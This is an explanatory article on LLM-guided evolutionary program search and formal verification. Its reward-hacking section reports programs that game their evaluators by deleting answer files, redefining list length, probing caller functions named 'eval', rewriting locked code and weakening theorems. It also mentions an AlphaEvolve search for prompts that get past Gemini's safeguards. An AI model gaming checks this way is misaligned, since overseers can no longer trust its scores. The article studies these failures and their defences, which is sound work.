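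An advantage of 1% to 4% is large for circle packing. For 26 circles in a square, AlphaEvolve's packing is only about 0.07% better than the best human one. The comparison also stopped while evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off, so Oved and colleagues describe their margins as lower bounds.

Evolution's advantage also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average advantage at equal tokens was 30% on the three computer-systems tasks, and on the broadcasting task it was between 53% and 59%. Evolution helped with both models that Oved and colleagues tried on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. They suggest that good solutions to this problem can be improved in many small steps, whereas on the other tasks a fresh attempt with GPT-5 mini is almost as good.

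The tokens can also go toward more work on each candidate. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) replaced single LLM replies with coding agents, which could run and debug a program before submitting it. Both versions used GPT-5.2-Codex and had 40 million tokens for the 26-circle problem.

| System | Candidates | Tokens per candidate | Best sum of radii |
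| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvolve, single replies | 1,510 | 26,500 | 2.541 |
| Vesper, coding agents | 452 | 89,600 | 2.636 |

For comparison, the best human packing has a sum of 2.634. The agents clearly used the tokens better, although the evidence comes from one task with two runs per system. They also worked inside an evolutionary loop with islands, so the experiment shows the value of better proposals but provides little evidence about whether the loop is necessary.

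*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a system that keeps only the best program so far, rather than a population. It gives the LLM that program's code and results, along with a list of the last 12 ideas. With Claude Fable 5.1 and an ordinary PC, it beat ten records on Packomania, a public database of circle packings, for $27.72. A separate checker confirmed that no circles overlapped, and Packomania accepted the results.

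Sander's own results show that the simple seed program beat all ten records before the LLM changed anything, so breaking them is not strong evidence against the need for a population. The LLM's edits then raised the total over 12 problem sizes from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1%. At least three-quarters of the margin over the old records came from the seed, which suggests that few people had seriously tried these sizes. Nearly all of the LLM's gain came in the first five rounds, which cost about $5, while the later rounds cost another $23.

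None of these experiments compares an evolutionary search with a single long-running agent given the same number of tokens. Oved and colleagues cite Beck and colleagues (2026), who argue that repeatedly editing the best verified solution can replace the whole database, but who measure resource use in hours instead of tokens. They also cite Gupta and colleagues (2026), who varied the parts of such systems on a fixed budget and found no design that was always best.

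### The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026

One of the most important algorithms that AI has found may not have come from evolutionary search. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". Trying every choice takes about 2^n steps. Researchers had reduced this to about 1.31^n, which is still exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, and many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it.

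*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. The algorithm can also count all the solutions. An internal Claude model found the algorithm's core on 16 October without human input, and there is a formal version of the result in the proof assistant Lean 4. OpenAI released a separate refutation, also found by AI, on 26 October, according to *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* in The New York Times.

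It is unclear whether Claude's search used an evolutionary loop. The abstract of Anthropic's paper credits the model and the Lean formalisation but doesn't describe how the search worked. The result is therefore not evidence for or against evolutionary search.

The problem is a poor fit for the kind of loop AlphaEvolve runs. Suppose one algorithm takes 2^(n/100) steps, which is exponential, and another takes 2^√n, which is subexponential. With 100 variables, the exponential one needs 2 steps and the other needs 1,024. The second catches up only at 10,000 variables, where both need 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could finish. An evaluator that timed the two programs would wrongly rank the exponential one higher at every size it could test. Only a proof can settle which is faster for all sufficiently large inputs, and a proof checker normally accepts or rejects without indicating how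 close a failed attempt came.

### Problems that suit the method

Evolutionary search needs a score for every candidate, so scoring must take little computing time. FunSearch required an evaluation of at most about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer candidates and can spend around 100 hours of computing on each, but 1,000 candidates would then take 100,000 hours. Scoring also has to be automatic, so Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require manual experiments, which rules out much of laboratory science.

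The score should also distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. This was a problem for GenProg, where a partial repair usually didn't raise the score. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues scored each program on both its best result and the number of random starts that reached it. A program that reached the same result more reliably could score higher even if it set no record.

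Bhan and colleagues solved the same problem by having every program produce two grids. The first earns points for its ones but gets −1 if it breaks the rule anywhere. The second may break the rule and earns up to half a point for breaking it less often than a random grid would. For example, a random 11×21 grid with 116 ones would contain about 446 forbidden patterns on average, so a second grid with 45 earns about 0.45. This bonus never lifts a program above one whose valid first grid has more ones, but it separates programs that would otherwise tie.

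Designing such a score can take longer than running the search. AlphaEvolve's users had to work out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months on this.

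## Programs that score well by defeating the evaluator

The program in Oved and colleagues' experiments that scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions is an example of reward hacking, which means raising the evaluator's score without serving the purpose the score stands for. Reward hacking has occurred in program searches since at least the 1990s, and LLMs have introduced new forms of it.

### A formal definition

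Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where the search looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, but "program" can stand in for "policy" throughout. Let J₁(π) be the true value of policy π and J₂(π) its value according to the proxy, the score that the search tries to raise. The two are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

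J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, the proxy prefers a policy that is actually worse.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable because it never ranks a worse result above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (true value 2).

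Even the safe proxy fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on the proxy, on average. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen scores 0, although the owner values its work at 1 and the other robot's at 0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if the policies include every small variation on some random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives them all the same value.

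They also proved that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this theorem fails in a special case, where the policies' behaviour varies along a single line, but otherwise holds. Programs up to a fixed length form a finite set, so the negative result does not rule out a safe score for them. The positive result guarantees only that a safe score exists, and the score a person wrote may not be that one.

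Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they call their definition arguably too strict. Under it, a pair is hackable even if the only misranked program is an excellent one with a poor score, which the search would never pick. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead proposes that hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than some baseline policy. In an evolutionary search, the seed program is a natural baseline.

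### Overfitting, bugs and luck

A high score can mislead for other reasons. The table uses the example of a search for a fast sorting program, where the evaluator runs each candidate on twenty lists.

| Problem | Example | How to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Returns an empty list, and the evaluator checks only that the output is in order | Stays high on new lists, collapses once the evaluator also checks the contents |
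| Overfitting to tests | Sorts the twenty lists but not others | Falls on new lists |
| Honest bug | Crashes on lists with repeated numbers | Repairing it does not lower the score |
| Lucky score | Ran while the computer happened to be idle | Falls when the same program runs again on the same lists |

The categories can overlap. A program that has the twenty correct answers written into it overfits, and it also defeats the evaluator.

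Luck needs no flaw in the program or the tests, only noise and many candidates. Suppose a search tries n equally good programs, and each score equals the true value plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The top score exceeds the true value by an average of

σ ∫ x · n · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw falls below x. For 10,000 programs this is about 3.85σ. If every program deserves 70 points and σ is 2 points, the winner will score 77.7 on average, though it is no better than the rest. The excess is about 2.5σ for 100 programs and 4.9σ for a million.

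Running the winner again corrects its inflated score with little extra computing, because the new score averages 70. This does not help the search, which has already been choosing parents by luck. Averaging 16 runs of every program cuts the noise to a quarter and the amount by which the winner's score is inflated to about 1.9 points, but takes 16 times as much computing.

Google DeepMind ran into this problem while searching for better ways to detect misuse of its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes, small classifiers that read an LLM's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve generated and tested about 2,500 probe designs. The final one had a weighted error of 2.53% on test data, compared with 3.53% for the type of probe the search started from, a smaller improvement than the scores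 during the search had suggested.

Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early gain came from noise. A probe's training starts from random numbers, and some starting points happen to do well on the particular score being used. They then trained each design from several starting points. Noise may not explain the whole shortfall, since the test data also differed in kind from the search data and included much longer prompts.

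### Early cases

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, GenProg was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program, but the tests checked only whether the output was in order, so it produced a program that returned the empty list shown in the table above. In another repair experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, after which the evaluator gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others. When an evaluator limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

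Other exploits relied on errors in a simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring programs higher for using less force. Some programs produced a force so large that it would have been disastrous in a real landing, but they got a perfect score because the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. After each mutation, the system measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received them. When Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that performed the tasks that sped up replication only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance.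 He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each lineage during the experiment itself.

Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the stories can't show how often exploits happen, but they do show that exploits can arise without intention. Evolution has no foresight, and GenProg had no representation of what a test was for. A random edit only has to produce the exploit once, because the evaluator then gives it a high score and the search copies it. In Ofria's experiment, the test selected for the exploit by removing every fast replicator that kept replicating during the test.

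### The cache that kept everything

The same thing can happen when an LLM writes the edits. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to look for a way to save memory while an LLM processes a prompt. The LLM stores intermediate results for every token in a cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself, and an eviction policy chooses which entries to discard. The evaluator measured how well the model answered questions about long prompts after the policy had run.

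Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6 while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with the whole cache, which made Poudel and colleagues suspicious. They checked which tokens the policies kept and found that they kept all of them. The original program chose the tokens with this line:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

The first part reorders the positions of all the tokens so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and the final `[-k:]` takes only those k. An edit had deleted those five characters, so with 1,000 tokens and room for 120, the program returned all 1,000 positions. The evaluator never counted them.

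When Poudel and colleagues put the five characters back, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, compared with 69.2 for an existing hand-designed method. The policy that scored 27.0 was bad at choosing tokens, but the search could not detect this because the program never discarded any. More test questions would not have helped, because the 95.6 came from the full benchmark, not just the small part used during the search.

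A second exploit appeared in a longer run, where the selection step lay outside the block of code that the LLM was supposed to edit. After 1,073 rounds, the search had found a genuine policy that scored 90.7. At round 1,264, a new program took the lead with 95.6, but the LLM had rewritten the selection step and dropped the same five characters. Comments in the file marked which code was locked, but OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them and the software did not enforce them.

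Some LLM-written exploits are much more elaborate than dropping a few characters, which could be a slip. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports that, on a cloud-scheduling task called CloudCast, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a program that inspected the chain of functions that had called it, looking for names such as "sim", "eval" and "runner". The program then tried to use these functions to score different solutions and keep the best. GenProg would have been very unlikely to assemble such code at random, but selection works the same way in both cases because it depends only on the score.

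### Exploits in AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. Reward hacking was a frequent failure. One user reported that a program had created its own type of list and "updated the meaning of length". Python lets a program define a new kind of object along with the code that reports its length, so an evaluator that measures the length runs the candidate's code and accepts whatever number it returns. The exploit was possible even though AlphaEvolve could not modify the evaluator.

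An evaluator can also leak the answer. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) had AlphaEvolve write programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to ask simple questions of an LLM that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. Each evaluation needed hundreds of calls, so the LLM had to be very cheap. Some phrasings of a question led it to name the function, for instance by saying that it was easy to tell whether 1/(x+6) was periodic. The highest-scoring programs were those that got it to reveal the function fastest.

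Georgiev and colleagues restricted the replies to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak. The programs then had to rely on the cheap model's judgement, which was often wrong on harder questions, and the final result was less reliable than the researchers had hoped. They also found programs that exploited approximate checks. For example, if an evaluator tests whether a function is positive by checking it at a list of points, a function that dips below zero between those points can pass.

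In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), AlphaEvolve had to find a quantity that falls as a geometric procedure makes progress. Early programs used a running count of the objects the procedure had created. That count changes at every step whether or not the procedure makes progress, so it gives no information about the geometry.

Kramár and colleagues encountered an exploit in a related search for prompts that get around Gemini's safeguards. They needed these prompts to test the probes. Their evaluator counted a missing response as a successful attack, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The exploits stopped scoring well once the evaluator counted a missing response as a failure.

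### How one exploit takes over a population

An evolutionary search uses its best programs as parents, so a single exploit can affect everything that follows. Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper, their system of coding agents, with five islands of at most five programs each. The search took 70% of parents from the top fifth by score, which on a full island is one program. If that program is an exploit, it becomes the parent of about 70% of the island's new candidates.

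The descendants of a program that exploits the evaluator usually inherit the exploit, and because they outscore valid programs, they replace them on their island. Copying between islands then spreads the exploit. Improvements to the code that does the actual task also stop affecting selection. In the 26-circle packing task, the best valid score is about 2.636, but some exploits scored over 10 billion, so an improvement from 2.60 to 2.63 makes no difference to which program becomes a parent.

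In the cache study, the search discarded the genuine policy that had scored 90.7 once the program that kept everything had the top score. Poudel and colleagues recovered the policy only because they went back through the run.

Vesper's results are less clear. The system has a second agent that inspects each candidate's code and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents. Ishibashi and colleagues ran the packing task with and without this agent, then excluded impossible scores from the results.

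| Model writing the programs | Access to past attempts | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score with inspection | Best valid score without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiments, inspection never improved the best valid score and lowered it in three of the four comparisons. These results don't support their argument that inspection protects the search when the model is strong enough to find exploits. Inspection also used tokens that could have gone towards more candidates, though with only two runs per setting, chance could explain much of the difference. The results suggest that an exploit doesn't always ruin a search, at least when it is absurd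 enough to filter out easily at the end.

### How well the defences work

Checking basic facts about the output takes little effort and completely blocks specific exploits, but it works only for properties that someone has thought to list. After the first exploit, Poudel and colleagues made the evaluator reject any policy of this type that returned the wrong number of tokens. They classed such a policy as invalid instead of giving it a low score, so it could not become a parent.

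In mathematics, the check can sometimes cover everything that matters. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to lower the best known bound on how fast the number of operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. The search used ordinary computer arithmetic, whose rounding errors could make an invalid solution look valid. A separate step converted the final solution to exact fractions, redid the calculation with them, and rounded any remaining approximation in the safe direction. Exploiting rounding errors might have wasted computing time, but it could not have produced a false bound.

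Isolation keeps candidate programs away from the evaluator's code and files. It would have stopped programs from deleting the answer files, and a program running in a separate process could not have found the CloudCast functions by inspecting its callers. But a program exploited AlphaEvolve's evaluator by redefining the length of a list, even though the evaluator was protected from changes. To stop that exploit, the evaluator would also have to accept only plain data, such as numbers and text, and do the counting itself. Nobody seems to have measured how many exploits isolation prevents on its own.

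The mathematicians' AlphaEvolve interface also had an agent that looked for known weaknesses in the evaluator before a run. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes the agent as effective against common exploits but reports that new ones still emerged often during the search. The study does not compare runs with and without the agent, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

Vesper's inspector works during the run and can catch exploits that nobody predicted. The 7.8% and 16.6% in the table are the shares it flagged, and it may have flagged some legitimate programs and missed some exploits. The inspector was also a less capable model than the one whose code it checked.

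*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* used a cruder filter. Genuine CloudCast solutions levelled off at a score of about 0.01, while exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above that score. This filter would also discard a genuine solution that scored that high, and it misses exploits that raise the score only slightly.

Held-out evaluation is good at exposing luck and overfitting, but a held-out set that repeats the same flawed measurement will miss the exploit, as the full benchmark did in the cache study. Measuring how much memory the policy saved would have exposed it immediately. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, comparing its results with measurements that the search did not optimise, and finding out why those measurements lag behind the optimised score before starting a larger run.

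### Does stronger search make exploits likelier?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Some program that defeats the evaluator scores higher than the best honest program.
2. The search is able to reach it.
3. A stronger search is more likely to reach high-scoring programs of any kind.
4. The evaluator stays the same.

The first premise, that a cheating program can outscore genuine ones, held in the cache study, where a policy that did nothing scored 95.6 and the best genuine policies scored about 91. It fails when the evaluator checks exactly what people want. For the cap sets that FunSearch looked for, a program can score 512 only by producing 512 points with no line among them, provided the checker has no bugs. The second premise, that the search can reach the cheating program, depends on the program space. Properly locking the selection step would have kept the search from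 reaching the cache exploit.

The third premise follows from arithmetic when "stronger" means more candidates. If each candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing an exploit, a search has about a 1% chance of finding one in 1,000 candidates and is almost certain to find one in a million. Difficulty may add to this effect, because honest progress gets harder near the limit while the exploit stays just as easy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in three puzzle games and found that most of the five models it tested used the loopholes more often as the puzzles got harder.

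The evidence is mixed on whether better models defeat the evaluator more often. In Vesper, only the more capable model produced programs that the inspector flagged. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time and a version with additional reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. That comparison concerns training rather than general ability, and the survey draws no general conclusion about scale from differences between models.

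*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite pattern. It measured the gap between coding agents' scores on visible and held-out tests, which includes ordinary overfitting. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The stronger ones had smaller gaps, but never zero. A better model is more likely to work out what the tests are for. Poudel and colleagues likewise suspect that a model with stronger reasoning would have been more likely to leave the locked code alone.

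*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also found less hacking as agents improved. A search repeatedly rewrote an AI research agent, and the rate of reward hacking on a separate set of programming tasks fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% and then 32% for later ones. The rate for a human-designed agent was 39%. The search chose between agents using different scores from the ones the agents tried to raise, which may have helped. There were only 38 test cases, so the last drop amounts to about three cases.

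Both effects can occur at once. Suppose a better model is ten times less likely to write an exploit, but the search tries 100 times as many candidates. In the example above, going from 1,000 candidates to 100,000 would then raise the chance of at least one exploit from about 1% to nearly 10%. A low exploit rate per program gives little protection if the search tries enough programs and always keeps the highest-scoring one. If the scores are also used to train the model, rewarding an exploit can change how the model behaves elsewhere.

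One can reply to the argument by rejecting its fourth premise, because people can strengthen the evaluator too. Lehman and colleagues report that in the GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly repaired programs. People can turn each exploit they find into a permanent check, and a short trial search is a good way to find exploits. Feldt's aircraft experiment led to research on using evolution to test software.

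This reply works well when a complete check exists and is quick to run, as is often the case for mathematical constructions. But even a proof checker can't help if an agent can change the statement of the theorem. Elsewhere, strengthening the evaluator takes a lot of human work. In the ranking-function project, the most time-consuming task was redesigning the evaluator and the rest of the set-up to match the mathematical goal. People also have to notice an exploit before they can fix it. A packing score of 10 billion is obviously wrong, but 95.6 looked suspicious only because the score with nothing discarded was 95.7. An exploit that raised a score by 2% would look like the kind of improvement these searches are meant to find.

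## Proof as the condition a candidate must meet

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets a formal specification on every input the specification covers. A search can require such a proof for each candidate instead of a test score. A candidate that works only on a few tested inputs then fails, and deleting the file of correct answers doesn't help a candidate pass, because the evaluator doesn't use one.

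### Hoare triples

Most proofs about programs build on a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, consists of a precondition P, a piece of code C and a postcondition Q. The triple is true if C, started in any state that satisfies P, always stops in a state that satisfies Q. A weaker version also allows C to run forever. Kodetzki and colleagues' specifications for pieces of Java had this form.

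This three-line program swaps two numbers without using a third variable:

```
x := x + y
y := x − y
x := x − y
```

If x is 3 and y is 5, the values go from (3, 5) to (8, 5), then (8, 3), then (5, 3). For any starting integers a and b, the goal has the precondition x = a and y = b and the postcondition x = b and y = a.

The proof works backwards from the postcondition. For an assignment such as x := x − y, replacing every x with x − y in the condition that must hold afterwards gives the condition that must hold before. This is the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition before the assignment that guarantees the required condition after it.

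| Point in the program | Condition | Simplified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After line 3 | x = b and y = a | |
| Before line 3 | x − y = b and y = a | |
| Before line 2 | x − (x − y) = b and x − y = a | y = b and x − y = a |
| Before line 1 | y = b and (x + y) − y = a | y = b and x = a |

The last row matches the precondition, so the triple holds for every pair of integers. Each step took only substitution and a little algebra, which a machine can do. A loop is harder because the proof needs an invariant and, to show that the loop stops, a quantity that shrinks on every pass but can't shrink forever. Finding these can take insight, but checking them is mechanical.

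The substitution rule assumes that x and y are separate variables. If both names refer to the same place in memory, and that place holds 5, the first line changes the value to 10 and the second changes it to 0, so the program erases the number instead of performing a swap. The proof is still valid, but it applies only where two names never refer to the same place.

### An untrusted search and a small checker

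A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step of a formal proof in a small core called the kernel. Most of the surrounding software helps people find proofs, and mistakes in it don't matter much because the kernel rejects a faulty proof wherever it came from. Lecture notes from MIT draw an analogy with cryptographic certificates, which the recipient can check without trusting the sender.

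In the earlier example, only about 9% of the programs that passed the tests were correct, however long the search ran. A million draws included 100 correct programs. Suppose the evaluator requires a proof instead, and the search finds one for only a tenth of those 100. The evaluator then accepts 10 programs, all of which meet the specification. Ten million draws yield about 100 accepted programs, again all correct.

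All of this assumes that the kernel is sound. If a bug in the kernel lets a false proof through, a large enough search may find it, as searches have done with other evaluators. One defence is to check each proof with several kernels written by different people. Disagreement between them exposes bugs that a single kernel would miss, according to a presentation from Lean (2026).

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes this division of labour in practice. People or AI agents rewrite a published cryptographic standard as a Lean specification, and people review it against the original. The tools Charon and Aeneas translate the Rust code into an equivalent Lean model. Agents then write the proofs, including the loop invariants. Lean checks the proofs, so users don't have to trust the agents that wrote them, but they do have to trust the review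 and the translation.

### Proof checking as a fast evaluator

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT, argues that proof can make evolutionary search both faster and safer. The argument has four premises:

1. An evolutionary search can go only as fast as its evaluator, and is only as good as what the evaluator can detect. Natural selection may need an animal's whole life to expose a weakness.
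2. Programs, unlike animals, have source code, so an evaluator can analyse them before they run.
3. A proof about the code covers every situation the program might meet. Tests can miss a serious flaw, much as a peacock's display can hide an illness.
4. A proof is quick to check, however hard it was to find. A team can therefore adopt a rival's improvement without trusting the rival or paying an expert to go through the whole design again.

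If all four hold, a search can have an evaluator that takes very little time and still covers every input.

The third premise is the strongest, as long as "every situation" means every situation in the mathematical model of the machine. The fourth is true of checking a proof, but somebody has to find the proof first. If the search finds it, that work is part of evaluating the candidate and can take far more computation than running a few tests. The first premise also has a drawback. As with 3-SAT, an evolutionary search can't tell from a bare verdict of accept or reject which rejected candidates are closer to correct, so it needs some other score to guide it, with proof as a condition for acceptance.

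Chlipala considers both writing the right specification for a powerful AI agent and finding proofs for large programs to be unsolved problems. A proof that a program meets the wrong specification could leave people worse off by giving them false confidence. In 2026 there was a great deal of progress, at least on finding proofs.

### CryptOpt

Counterexample-driven genetic programming, which Krzysztof Krawiec, Iwo Błądek and Jerry Swan presented in 2017, was an early attempt to guide evolution with a score and also require a proof. It puts Koza's population of program trees inside a loop like CEGIS. A program's score is the number of tests it passes. Only a program that passes them all goes to the solver, and the loop accepts it only if the solver proves it correct. If the solver finds a counterexample instead, that becomes a new test for the whole population. The method worked on small functions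 of the kind a solver can verify automatically.

CryptOpt, which Chlipala helped to develop, splits the work differently. Timing on a real processor ranks the candidates, and a proof settles whether the winner is correct. It builds on Fiat Cryptography, a compiler that generates the arithmetic inside encryption software and comes with a machine-checked proof that its output computes the right functions. All the major web browsers use code from it. Early versions generated C, which an ordinary compiler then turned into machine code, and the result was much slower than the best hand-written assembly. CryptOpt searches for faster assembly code:

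1. Start with a version of the function in assembly, the readable form of machine code.
2. Make a small random change, such as swapping the order of two instructions that don't depend on each other.
3. Run the old and new versions on the target processor and time them.
4. Keep the faster one and go back to step 2.
5. When the search ends, check that the winner computes the same function as Fiat Cryptography's original.

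The edits in step 2 are supposed to preserve what the program computes, but the software that makes them could have bugs, and an error in encryption code can be a security hole. The equivalence checker in step 5 catches any such error. It runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers and simplifies the resulting formulas. For example, (a + b) + c and b + (c + a) reduce to the same sum.

No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, but this checker's task is easier because the programs have no loops and CryptOpt's developers designed the search and the checker together, so that a valid candidate should always pass. They also proved in Rocq that the checker is right whenever it accepts. Users therefore don't need to trust the random search, and CryptOpt doesn't use a C compiler. It has set speed records for particular algorithms on particular processors.

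Gorantala and colleagues' AlphaEvolve search for faster encryption code had no equivalent of step 5, so a programmer still had to review the winning code. Chlipala suggests replacing CryptOpt's random edits with proposals from an LLM. The checker could stay unchanged, however strange the proposals were.

### Quantum programs that nobody can run

In a November 2026 Google study, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues had LLM agents search for quantum programs that need fewer resources and accepted only those with a proof in Lean. No existing computer can test these programs, because quantum computers big enough to run them don't exist yet and ordinary computers can simulate only small or special cases.

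For each problem, the researchers wrote a Lean file with the definitions, a theorem about correctness and a theorem about cost. They left gaps marked "sorry", Lean's placeholder for something missing. In a problem from fusion research, the agents had to fill in the number of extra working qubits, the circuit, its claimed cost and the proofs of both theorems. (A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit.)

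The correctness theorems are Hoare triples, adapted to quantum states. Such a state can satisfy a condition to a degree, anywhere between 0 and 1. If E[Δ ⊨ Θ] is the degree to which state Δ satisfies condition Θ, then the triple {Θ} P {Ψ} means that for every starting state Δ,

E[Δ ⊨ Θ] ≤ E[P(Δ) ⊨ Ψ]

The final state must satisfy the postcondition to at least the degree that the starting state satisfied the precondition. When the only degrees are 0 and 1, this requirement is the same as the ordinary triple's.

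The agents ran on Gemini 4 Carbon. Each researcher set up a team, which could be a single agent or a hierarchy with specialists for circuit design, error analysis and proof. The researchers gave no hints about how to solve the problems. Teams shared their best verified programs on a wiki, along with useful lemmas and notes on dead ends. By default, a new program replaced the old one only if it cut the cost by at least 5%. Every four hours, the agents met in an online forum to criticise each other's ideas. Shirobokov and colleagues traced the savings in the three scientific problems and found that, on average, 61% came from ideas within a team, 24% from the forum and 15% from the wiki.

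An agent that can edit files could cheat by weakening the theorem so that it covers a single input instead of all of them, or by changing the definition of cost so that operations with a high cost count as zero. It could also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. If the new axiom contradicts the others, Lean will accept a proof of any statement.

To prevent this, an independent verifier reran every submission in a clean environment that the agents could not access. It compared the theorems, and every definition they depend on, with a frozen copy of the specification. The proof could use only Lean's three standard axioms and could contain no "sorry". The cost in the theorem also had to match the cost the agents reported.

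In four of the five problems, the measure of resource use is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of T gates, operations that take many resources on error-corrected quantum computers.

| Problem | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arcsine of a 25-bit number | more than 1.08 × 10^8 | 3.70 × 10^5 | more than 290 times |
| Energy that a fast particle loses in fusion fuel | 5.42 × 10^15 | 4.59 × 10^14 | 11.8 times |
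| Light-driven changes in a 47-atom molecule | 4.98 × 10^15 | 6.06 × 10^14 | 8.2 times |
| Energy levels of an enzyme that breaks down drugs | 1.09 × 10^12 | 4.37 × 10^11 | 2.5 times |

The fifth problem was to find marked items in a long list by making several queries at once. The new programs were up to 2.57 times as fast as earlier ones at finding all the items, and up to 1.22 times as fast at finding any one, measured in rounds of queries.

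The largest number in the table, for arcsine, depended least on proof. An ordinary computer can simulate a restricted family of arcsine circuits, so the agents first searched within that family and checked each candidate in seconds. This reduced the cost to 4.15 × 10^5, about 1/260 of the baseline. Lifting the restriction and relying on Lean proofs reduced it by another 11%.

The other savings are smaller but better show why proof is needed, since simulation could not have checked the circuits. Most of the gain in the fusion problem came from one idea. The earlier circuit had to allow for any arrangement of electrons, including impossible ones with many electrons crowded together. The new circuit moves the electrons onto a grid in space, where quantum mechanics permits at most two at any point, and uses this limit to cut the number of steps by a factor of 12.8. Each step needs 1.42 times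 as many T gates, but the number of qubits fell from 5,650 to 4,338. The overall saving is therefore a factor of 12.8 ÷ 1.42 × 5,650 ÷ 4,338, or about 11.7.

The baselines also look fair. Shirobokov and colleagues first applied other researchers' recent improvements to the best published circuit for the enzyme, which cut the resources it needed by about half. They could have reported a roughly fivefold reduction by comparing their result with the published figure instead.

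Proof did not eliminate reward hacking. Some candidates exploited the way a specification counted Toffoli gates, another type of operation, and improved their official scores without improving the circuit. Their proofs were valid, so the verifier accepted them. The fault was in the frozen specification, which the researchers had to revise.

### Success rates on verified-code benchmarks

In a benchmark for verified code, a model receives a formal specification and has to write both a program and a proof that a proof checker accepts. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues released the vericoding benchmark, which covers three languages, in September 2025. AlgoVeri followed in February 2026 with 77 classical algorithms.

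| Benchmark | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vericoding (2025) | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| AlgoVeri (2026) | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

AlgoVeri's problems are textbook algorithms, which need more elaborate invariants than many of the short exercises in the older set, so the comparison doesn't show that models got worse in five months.

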